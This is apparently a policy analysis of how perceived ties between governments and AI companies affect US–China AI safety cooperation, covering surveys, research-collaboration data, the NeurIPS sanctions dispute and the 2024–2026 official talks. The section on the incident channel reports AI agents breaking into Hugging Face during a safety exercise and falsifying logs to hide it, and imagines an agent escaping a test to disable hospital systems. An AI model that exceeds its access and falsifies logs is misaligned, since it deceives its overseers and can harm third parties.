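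People in all six countries preferred the UN to lead, and they liked broad participation and some form of enforcement. The preference for the UN is consistent with what Gallego and colleagues had suggested before the survey, that people might suspect the US and China of serving their own interests. But some respondents may just like the UN, or dislike China because of trade or Taiwan. The proposals named governments and international bodies, not companies, so the results cannot show whether people thought a country's AI companies were too close to its government. The results do suggest that a joint testing scheme would be more popular if a neutral body proposed it.

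An older experiment asked directly about cooperation with China. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, is based on a survey of 2,000 Americans. All of them read that an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, some also read one of three short news articles:

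- A National Security Council official said the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed for AI to benefit all people.

All participants then judged two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages. Its examples of cooperation were joint work between American and Chinese AI laboratories and common safety standards.

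On average, Americans weakly agreed with both more military AI investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. The articles had little effect on the answers. Musk's warning did reduce agreement with military investment by 27%, but Hawking's similar warning had no comparable effect, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the Musk result.

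The cooperation statement is unusually relevant because it mentions joint laboratory work. However, it combines that work with common standards, so respondents could not say that they would accept standards but keep Chinese researchers out of American laboratories. The survey also predates ChatGPT, the controls on advanced chips and most of the current suspicion of Chinese AI companies.

Two later experiments tried to change Americans' attitudes towards international cooperation on advanced AI. One led people to consider whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent system, and the other asked participants to imagine being a president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither had a significant effect, but with 39 and 40 participants, they could have detected only a very large one.

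### What studies of Chinese investment can add

Scholars have studied suspicion of Chinese companies for longer in the context of foreign investment. Tingley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Inward FDI*, examined 569 attempts by Chinese companies to buy American ones between 1999 and 2014. They searched government press releases, congressional records and local newspapers for statements of opposition, and found them for 60 deals, or about one in ten.

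Opposition was more likely in three kinds of industry:

- **Security-sensitive industries.** This category was broad. It included companies with military contracts or export-controlled technology, but also regional banks and small mining companies.
- **Economically distressed industries.** Unemployment in these was above the national average.
- **Industries where China had been less open.** American companies there had completed a smaller share of their own attempted purchases in China the year before.

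Tingley and colleagues included state ownership only as a control variable. They classified a buyer as state-owned if a government body was its ultimate owner. This measure captures actual ownership but not American politicians' suspicions, which can differ from it. In a 2007 speech against a deal involving Huawei, Representative Thaddeus McCotter called the buyer "Communist China's Huawei Technologies", although Huawei says that its employees own it.

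The finding about reciprocity may be the most useful one for AI. Later survey experiments in the US and China also found that people care whether the other country is open to investment from their own. If officials feel similarly about AI, even those who trusted the inspectors would resist a one-sided request to inspect Chinese models. An offer to let Chinese experts examine American models on the same terms might help, even if no one changed their mind about which companies answer to the state.

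Other research suggests that much of the suspicion is about China itself. Zeng and Li (2019), in *Geopolitics, Nationalism, and Foreign Direct Investment*, studied how Americans' perception of China as a threat relates to their attitudes towards Chinese investment. Someone who sees China as a threat may object to a Chinese buyer regardless of who owns the company.

In a more recent experiment, people choosing between hypothetical investment proposals were 40 percentage points less likely to choose a Chinese investor than an otherwise identical one from the European Union. A Chinese buyer had to save about 40% more jobs than a European or American one for people to consider the offers equivalent. Giving people brief information beforehand did not significantly change either result. If attitudes to AI companies are as fixed, a company would gain little by publicly stating that it is independent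 of its government.

These findings on Chinese investment may not fully apply to AI safety cooperation. A company that buys an American firm gains lasting control over its technology and jobs, while a partner in a safety project may receive only one set of test results, and either side can end the arrangement at any time. If OpenAI and Shanghai AI Lab compared their evaluations, no American factory jobs would be at stake, so one of the main causes of opposition to Chinese investment would be absent. Both cases raise the fear that technical knowledge will reach the other country's military, and that fear is probably stronger in frontier AI.

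### Whom the public trusts with AI

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries in spring 2025 and asked how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share who had at least some trust was 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. The survey did not include China, so these figures do not measure how Chinese people see American regulation.

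Despite China's low score, many people think its AI is advanced. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the London consultancy Public First. In 11 of the countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. But many of the people who considered China more capable did not consider it more trustworthy.

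People can also give regulation a low rating without believing that companies serve the state. Someone might distrust Chinese regulation because they expect officials to use AI for surveillance, or American regulation because they think the ties are too loose and Washington lets companies do as they like.

Polls in the United States find support for both US leadership in AI and outside oversight of it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, most respondents rated the importance of US dominance high on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). The 2,000 American adults surveyed in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* also wanted the US to dominate and strongly disliked the prospect of Chinese dominance. But when they chose among six kinds of organisation to oversee powerful AI systems, including the US government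 and private companies, they preferred multinational and public-private partnerships.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) found that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less favourable than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The firm had found similar results in March 2025 among 2,299 registered voters. These voters supported rules for American companies, though, which doesn't mean they would support sharing anything with Chinese ones.

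Support for cooperation with China in general is fairly broad. In a June 2025 poll of Americans by the Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans, most respondents favoured more cooperation on "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries", according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). That wording could cover many issues, including student visas and fentanyl, so a person could agree with it and still object to AI safety talks or to letting a Chinese laboratory test an American model.

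The best Chinese evidence on this question comes from students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Four-fifths agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. About 61% thought US–China cooperation would probably be necessary to develop AI safely. Some of these students may later work at a frontier developer or in a ministry, which makes their views more relevant than those of students in general. But they don't represent the Chinese population, and people in China may hesitate to criticise official policy in a survey.

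Lawfare cites a 47-country KPMG survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. This optimism could make joint safety work seem less urgent to the Chinese public, but it could also make the public less hostile to a deal that keeps American technology available.

### Ties that reassure at home and worry people abroad

Closer supervision of AI companies is popular in both countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in seven countries. People in China, the US, Britain and Germany preferred that governments, rather than companies, have authority over AI. Across the seven countries, people also preferred international to national regulation, and safety to innovation.

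This creates a problem for a government that wants to both satisfy its own public and reassure a rival. An American law that let officials inspect every frontier model would probably be popular at home, but Beijing could see it as a way to give the US military early access to those models. Americans would probably see a similar Chinese law the same way. The survey covered the regulation of uses such as policing and workplace management, so it does not show whether people would feel differently about the most capable models.

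Similarly, the military contracts that make Chinese officials suspicious of an American company may do it little political harm at home, judging by US surveys. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 49% of Americans had confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public interest. Only university researchers scored higher, at 50%, while technology companies and the UN scored lower. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports that Americans rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, including finding potential targets for air strikes, at an average of 4.88 on a seven-point scale.

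*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that machine learning researchers trust the UN more than the American public does, with average scores of 1.74 and 1.06 on similar four-point scales. Safety projects need the people who build and test models, so researchers' confidence in an international host may matter more than the public's. The survey took place before frontier AI became a central issue in US–China relations, and researchers' views may have changed since.

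Public opinion is also a poor substitute for officials' judgement. A voter who wants cooperation does not have to decide which test results to hand over, and has not read the intelligence reports about DeepSeek or Anthropic. Gallego and colleagues accept that opinion may matter less than other factors, but point out that it can limit what governments do when nationalism and distrust are growing. The American polls suggest that this limit is looser than talk of an AI race implies. No comparable Chinese evidence shows how much freedom Beijing believes it has.

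### What investigations did to joint research

Studies of scientific papers record what people did, so they are a useful check on surveys. Most of the evidence comes from American investigations into scientists' links with China. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the US, started inquiries into undisclosed foreign ties a few months before the Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018.

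Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang studied the NIH inquiries in a 2024 paper. They followed more than 100,000 scientists in the US from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries. After the inquiries began, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others. The decline was sharper in fields that had received more NIH money and had more collaboration with China.

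The comparison matters because the pandemic disrupted research everywhere. If closed laboratories and cancelled flights alone had hurt the scientists with Chinese partners, those with partners in Germany or Japan should have suffered too. The control is imperfect because China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied the China Initiative's effects on Chinese researchers in a 2023 paper. Among those who had previously worked with Americans, the average quality of publications and of co-authors fell. The declines were larger for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. Researchers also worked less with American co-authors and moved towards more basic research.

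In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the US. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Most of them had never been under investigation.

This is the best available evidence that official suspicion of ties to the Chinese state can reduce joint technical work, but it does not show that the scientists themselves became more suspicious. A biologist in Boston might think a colleague in Shanghai was completely independent of the government and still end their project, because she could now lose her career over an omission on a grant form. An agreement that protected approved AI safety projects from this kind of legal risk might therefore restore some cooperation without changing what officials believe about Chinese institutions.

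The effect could be weaker or stronger at a frontier developer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not depend on government grants, so the US government cannot threaten them in quite the same way. But they do want defence contracts and security clearances, and their best methods are trade secrets. An engineer there may have much more to lose from a careless conversation than a university chemist, who normally intends to publish everything.

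### Sanctions lists and the NeurIPS dispute

Less measured evidence exists on how the Entity List affects research. Publishing a paper with a listed institution is usually legal, but a listing can restrict the institution's access to research tools. In 2020, the American company MathWorks cut off two listed universities in Harbin from MATLAB, software that engineers use for calculations and simulations. AI safety research also depends on software and computing power, so a listed laboratory could be allowed to discuss a joint test but unable to run it.

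Organisers can also go further than the law requires. In May 2019, after the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, the engineering association IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers. Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended work with one of IEEE's societies. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

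In March 2026, the California-based foundation behind the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important meetings in AI research, announced that it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions, saying it had to comply with American law. Baptista reported for Reuters that this expanded an earlier, narrower restriction. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were among the companies affected, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The policy also caused confusion about whether researchers at sanctioned institutions could still edit or review papers, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reported.

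Chinese scientists reacted within days. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned in protest and that the China Computer Federation had urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, announced a boycott.

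NeurIPS reversed the policy on 27 March and apologised, saying it had meant to apply only a sanctions list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The effects persisted in late April. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that Chinese professional bodies had revoked funding for scientists who wanted to attend, and that some scientists were refusing invitations to help oversee the review of papers.

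The organisers relied on a database of sanctioned organisations and did not accuse any particular researcher of working for the state. Some organisations were listed because of alleged links to the Chinese military, and others, such as the facial recognition company Megvii, because of surveillance in Xinjiang. Although the organisers adopted the policy for legal reasons, it gave a Huawei scientist the impression that an American conference regarded her employer as unacceptable, and reversing the policy could not undo that impression.

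The boycott may also have reinforced American suspicions that the state controls Chinese science. The Chinese association that called it is a national body under Communist Party leadership, and it used travel money to influence where scientists presented their work. But individual researchers had their own reasons to be angry, and we can't tell from the public reporting how many would have stayed away without pressure.

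### Did research cooperation grow as policy cooperation fell?

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay contest runner-up, argues that research cooperation "did not collapse; it intensified" while the second Trump administration abandoned joint policy. Yaqi Li cites continuing dialogues, a shared glossary of AI terms, and a 2025 statement of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. He suggests that this work survived because private foundations pay for most of it, so unlike climate cooperation, it did not need political sponsors.

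These examples show that contacts continued, but not that they intensified, because Li doesn't count the same activity before and after January 2025. His examples are also mostly about governance, where participants compare definitions and discuss rules. Experts can agree on what "frontier model" means without learning how to test one. The other half of the claim is now out of date, because the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel.

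Counts of papers suggest that technical cooperation grew quickly for a decade and then levelled off. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found about four times as many joint US–China AI publications in 2021 as in 2010, but an increase of only 2.1% in the final year. WIRED counted 134 NeurIPS papers with authors from institutions in both countries in 2024, out of 4,497, and 141 out of 5,290 in 2025. The number of joint papers rose by about 5% while their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, so "roughly stable" is a fairer description than growth or decline.

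Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and remained the largest in the following years. They excluded 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their count ends before the period Li describes. Most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author.

Co-authorship could fall for reasons other than increased suspicion. Fewer Chinese students in American universities would lead to fewer joint papers some years later, as would stricter visa rules. Chinese researchers also have many more strong colleagues at home than they did in 2010, and less need for American partners. The number of joint papers also changes when scientists move between countries, because a paper by two Chinese friends counts as international if one of them works at Stanford.

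Company research is even harder to measure in this way. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that the American company opened in China in 1998. In 2015 its researchers introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical to train and that developers around the world then used. A count of papers by country would show little of this, because everyone involved worked for the same company. Today's frontier developers also keep many of their methods secret, so an end to technical contact between them might not appear in publication data.

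Li describes suspicion of state ties as a practical problem. China's AI safety network includes government-linked institutes, and he writes that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author's position is independent or reflects the state's message. This limits which joint projects they think are feasible. He offers no measurements. The concern is most serious for work that depends on a partner's judgement, such as a joint assessment of how dangerous a model is. If a method is published with open code, a sceptical reader can check the result by running the code, regardless of who employs the researchers.

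## Official talks between the two governments, 2024–2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The channel then lapsed until 2026. Over the same period, each side's public suspicion of the other's AI companies grew. Trump and Xi still discussed AI at all three of their meetings between May and November 2026, which suggests that suspicion alone does not keep the governments from talking. They agreed on little, however, and suspicion of companies is one of several possible reasons.

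| Meeting | Who led | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | A new AI dialogue, which only Beijing formally announced |
| Washington, September 2026 | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, then Trump and Xi | First session of the dialogue; an incident channel in principle |
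| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account |

### Geneva, May 2024

The senior director for technology on the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America led China's. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan lists the other Chinese participants: the science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency) and the Party's foreign affairs commission. He believes the Commerce Department was the only other American participant, and neither country's list includes a company.

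Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the meeting as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing technological risk. The two governments issued no joint statement. The US called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China called the discussion "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said it had objected strongly to American restrictions on its AI industry.

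The complaints raised in the talks were about governments. According to Geopolitechs, "misuse" probably meant surveillance and disinformation. Neither side is reported to have asked whether the other's companies were independent of their government. Those ties were still part of the context, because the US defends its chip controls partly by arguing that Chinese firms would pass the benefits of the chips to the military.

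The clearest sign of mistrust came later, when Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, told reporters that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States" and had often sent diplomats who lacked technical knowledge of AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. Her complaint is about Chinese officials and does not mention companies. It is also a little unfair, since gathering information is a main purpose of such talks and the Americans presumably hoped to learn from them too. Sheehan's list does include China's main AI regulator, but the regulator may not have sent technical experts.

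### Lima and the long gap

At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Lima statement did not depend on any company's compliance, because each government owns its nuclear weapons and employs the people who would launch them. This fits the idea that agreement is easier where companies are irrelevant. It fits equally well with the explanation that both presidents were willing to promise something they already intended to do and that nobody could check.

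The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington two months later. Asia Society blames its staffing. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, so no agency with technical expertise and authority over frontier models had a stake in continuing it. That is plausible, but a new president with other priorities could have dropped a well-staffed channel just as easily. Geopolitechs describes the second Trump administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and much more interested in chips and computing power.

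Some prominent Chinese figures wanted the talks to resume. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their revival at Davos in January 2026, and that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference the next month. Neither was speaking for the government. Asia Society and Geopolitechs do not attribute the gap in the talks to suspicion of companies.

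### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House issued no matching statement. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said "We talked about it", but that it was hard to put them up "when we are competing with each other".

Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would work out a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The subject was a shrewd choice because it puts both governments on the same side against criminals and terrorists and leaves aside what either of them does with AI. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at something broader before the summit when he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". Bessent expected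 talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

Companies were much more visible in Beijing than in Geneva. Sixteen executives reportedly travelled with Trump, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook. Axios noted that the heads of the leading AI firms were not on the list, although Musk's companies include xAI. The Straits Times later reported that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also attended the summit. Their presence does not mean that any of them took part in the discussion of AI risk.

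In the same CNBC interview, Bessent argued against heavy regulation at home, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been "very good partners with the U.S. government" and that everything they had done was voluntary. A Chinese official could have drawn two less welcome conclusions from this, that the companies work closely with the American state and that the state has not bound them to anything.

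Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, writing during the visit, favoured exchanges on safety incidents and model testing methods, provided they were reciprocal. She thought Beijing could accept these, but wrote that it would not agree to join assessment or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". By late August the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian was demanding proof that American companies faced the same rules as everyone else.

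### Washington, September 2026

The new dialogue began inside the trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group United Daily News. China's Ministry of Commerce called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Berkowitz says Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents.

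That session took place less than two weeks after the American security agencies' advisory on distillation. The same ministry that rejected the advisory also announced the dialogue. Suspicion of companies therefore did not prevent a meeting, even when officials had recently expressed it.

Xi's state visit followed, from 23 to 25 September. Both governments' accounts describe plans for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence throughout and mentions no agreement about the term. The White House promised the next meeting "by November", and Xinhua said it would be in November. The governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI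 safety channel* (2026).

The disagreement about the name is probably harmless, though it could cause trouble if officials have to decide whether a crude but destructive program counts as an "SI incident".

The two governments differ more over what the dialogue is for. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Three days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

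The foreign ministry also seems to have lost the leading role it had in Geneva. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported that on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the dialogue would next meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested he ask the department in charge.

### Shenzhen and the meetings after it

In a speech on 10 November, ahead of that month's summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour on 19 November. Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention the chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even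 as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The American account of the agreement goes well beyond the Chinese one. Bessent announced a shared rule that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying only that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which could apply to civilian as well as military systems. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems.

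Bessent's version is unclear too. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the first rule would cover a drone that picks its own route around a storm. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

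Like the Lima statement, this one concerns what governments do with their own forces. Companies matter more here than they did for nuclear weapons because armed forces use commercial models, but an officer would still have to approve a strike.

Huang resigned from Nvidia that autumn, shortly before the summit, after The New York Times reported that he had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. Reuters has not confirmed them, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that company secrets had leaked. Trump and Xi still met. Bessent said the matter did not come up between them, while Trump said he had not talked about it much with Xi, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

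The second session of the dialogue did not take place alongside the summit, as experts had expected. According to udn, the two governments set it for 27 November and prepared for it through the trade negotiations. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column published on 24 November, still described it as upcoming. As of 26 November, the session had no result yet.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They already have trade issues to discuss there, namely tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

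Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, a dispute over tariffs could suspend it for reasons unrelated to AI companies, and observers could easily mistake the suspension for a sign of distrust. The arrangement also has an advantage, since the trade talks have a regular schedule and involve senior leaders on both sides, both of which the Geneva channel seems to have lacked.

### How an incident warning would travel

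The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed to, and it depends on companies at almost every step. The channel would be needed if, for example, an AI agent broke out of an American developer's test and shut down a hospital's computers in Chengdu.

The developer first has to notice the attack, which can be hard if its agents hide what they did. According to VOA, in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. The hospital may well find out before the developer does. Chinese investigators would then see an attack from American servers and have no explanation for it.

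Washington next has to learn of the incident from the company. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A company has reasons to delay because reporting would mean admitting a security failure and describing what an unreleased model can do, and part of that description might end up in Beijing.

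A reporting rule would also create a new tie between the companies and the state. A Chinese official who already thinks American developers answer to Washington could take their confidential reports to a federal office as further evidence. But without those reports, Washington would have little information to share with Beijing.

Then someone has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer warnings than Triolo's and protect more company secrets. But the many small warnings under Triolo's threshold might be useful, because a government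 that had already received accurate reports of minor accidents would have some basis for judging later ones.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but in the first hours after the Chengdu shutdown, Beijing would not know whether it was an accident or an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that other countries could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack.

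The last step is to tell the other government and be believed, which depends on perceived government–industry ties. In an illustration with invented numbers, Beijing initially sees a 25% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion and expects a warning after 90% of genuine accidents.

| What Beijing believes about the company | Chance of a false "accident" warning after an ordered attack | Estimate that the attack was ordered, after a warning | Estimate after silence |
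|---|---|---|---|
| It would readily join in a cover story | 60% | 18% | 57% |
| It is too independent to lie for the state | 10% | 4% | 75% |

The same warning is far more reassuring when the company looks independent. But a channel is worth having even between governments that suspect each other's companies. In the top row, a warning cuts the estimate from 25% to 18%, while silence more than doubles it. The problem would be the same if a Chinese company's agent shut down an American hospital, except that many American officials would probably start with an estimate well above 25%.

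Washington could make its warning more convincing by including evidence such as the instructions the developer gave the agent, the logs, and the software flaw the agent used. But the instructions and logs could expose the developer's methods, and the flaw may exist in thousands of other systems, which the recipient could exploit before anyone repairs them. China's foreign intelligence service takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, according to Sheehan, and the NSA has both offensive and defensive duties. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful in times of high tension, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

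A partial solution would be to send the warning in stages. The sender could first report only that an accident had happened, which systems were affected and how to stop the damage, then provide technical evidence if the other side asked for it. That would protect the company at the start, but the other side would have to take the first message on trust when trust was lowest.

### Who should talk to whom

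A warning also has to reach a body that can understand it and act on it. Asia Society argues that neither government has such a body, because in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with authority. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

Among US agencies, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but its agreements with developers are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. The NSA has technical skill and political influence, but an intelligence agency is awkward to include in a first meeting with China. The Treasury leads the talks because Bessent does, but it has a small staff and little history in AI. The Energy Department has more relevant experience than either the Treasury or the diplomats. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help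 someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

China's system is no easier to deal with. Sheehan finds that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while the powerful ones have little experience with foreigners or little interest in meeting them. He cautions that outsiders can see only part of the system.

| Chinese body | Reason to talk to it | Drawback |
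|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Runs compulsory registration and testing; reports to a commission that Xi's chief of staff chairs | Domestic focus, long concerned mainly with political content |
| NDRC | Coordinates AI policy between ministries; close to He Lifeng | Nobody outside knows how well the coordination works |
| Science ministry | Advises the leadership on where AI is heading | Small direct role in regulation |
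| Foreign ministry | Experienced in international talks on AI | Cannot direct the agencies that manage AI |
| CnAISDA | Some member institutes test models | Not formally part of the government; no clear powers of its own |

Sheehan argues that the right Chinese counterpart depends on the subject. He would choose the Cyberspace Administration for testing and safety standards, perhaps as head of a working group, and the NDRC for AI policy in general. Sheehan also correctly expected He Lifeng to be Bessent's natural counterpart.

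Perceived ties make the choice harder because expertise in frontier AI tends to come from working with companies or intelligence agencies. In April 2026, according to Asia Society, the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of CAISI, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The US government's objection to an American company's influence thus deprived its own testing centre of a technical leader. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be a useful partner in technical talks, but it is on the US Entity List.

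Asia Society also describes how this could affect the talks themselves. When Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to judge its safety, people in Washington can easily see the request as an attempt to obtain American technology. Beijing, in turn, has more reason to see American developers as part of the national security state when they work closely with their government. The account is credible, but it is an outside analysis and does not cite a negotiator who refused something for either reason.

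### Why the talks have produced so little

Some experts would dispute that the results are disappointing. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sheehan thinks the most important safety measures will, for now, be domestic ones that each government takes for its own reasons. By these standards, two or three useful meetings a year would be a success. But the governments have promised a working channel for emergencies, and its scope was still unclear two months after they announced it.

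A lack of expertise and authority explains that delay well. Someone has to write the threshold, staff the line and decide what a company must disclose, and neither government has given all of that work to one agency. It explains less well when the talks stopped and started. Neither country had closed the gap by May 2026, yet the presidents revived the dialogue. Asia Society limits its own argument, accepting that mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental.

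The wrong choice of counterparts probably weakened the Geneva talks. It explains less about the 2026 talks, in which a treasury secretary with the president's confidence dealt with a member of China's Politburo. Those talks may still lack engineers. Hart said in May that she would judge China's seriousness by whether technical experts took part.

Competition is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because Trump gave it as his reason in both May and September. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so the United States has little wish to accept limits and China has little wish to freeze its position.

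Chip controls have caused friction in every phase of the talks, from the Chinese objections in Geneva to the new rules three days before Shenzhen, but they have not stopped the talks. The controls may be one way that perceived government–industry ties affect cooperation. Washington restricts chips partly because it expects Chinese companies to share the benefits with the military, and Beijing brings its resentment of the controls to the safety talks. That expectation could then limit cooperation even if nobody mentions it when discussing AI risk.

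In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable AI rules. Those statements are compatible if each country writes its own rules. Trump's position rules out the UN-centred system that Beijing wants, but it doesn't rule out an emergency line between the two capitals, which needs no global regulator.

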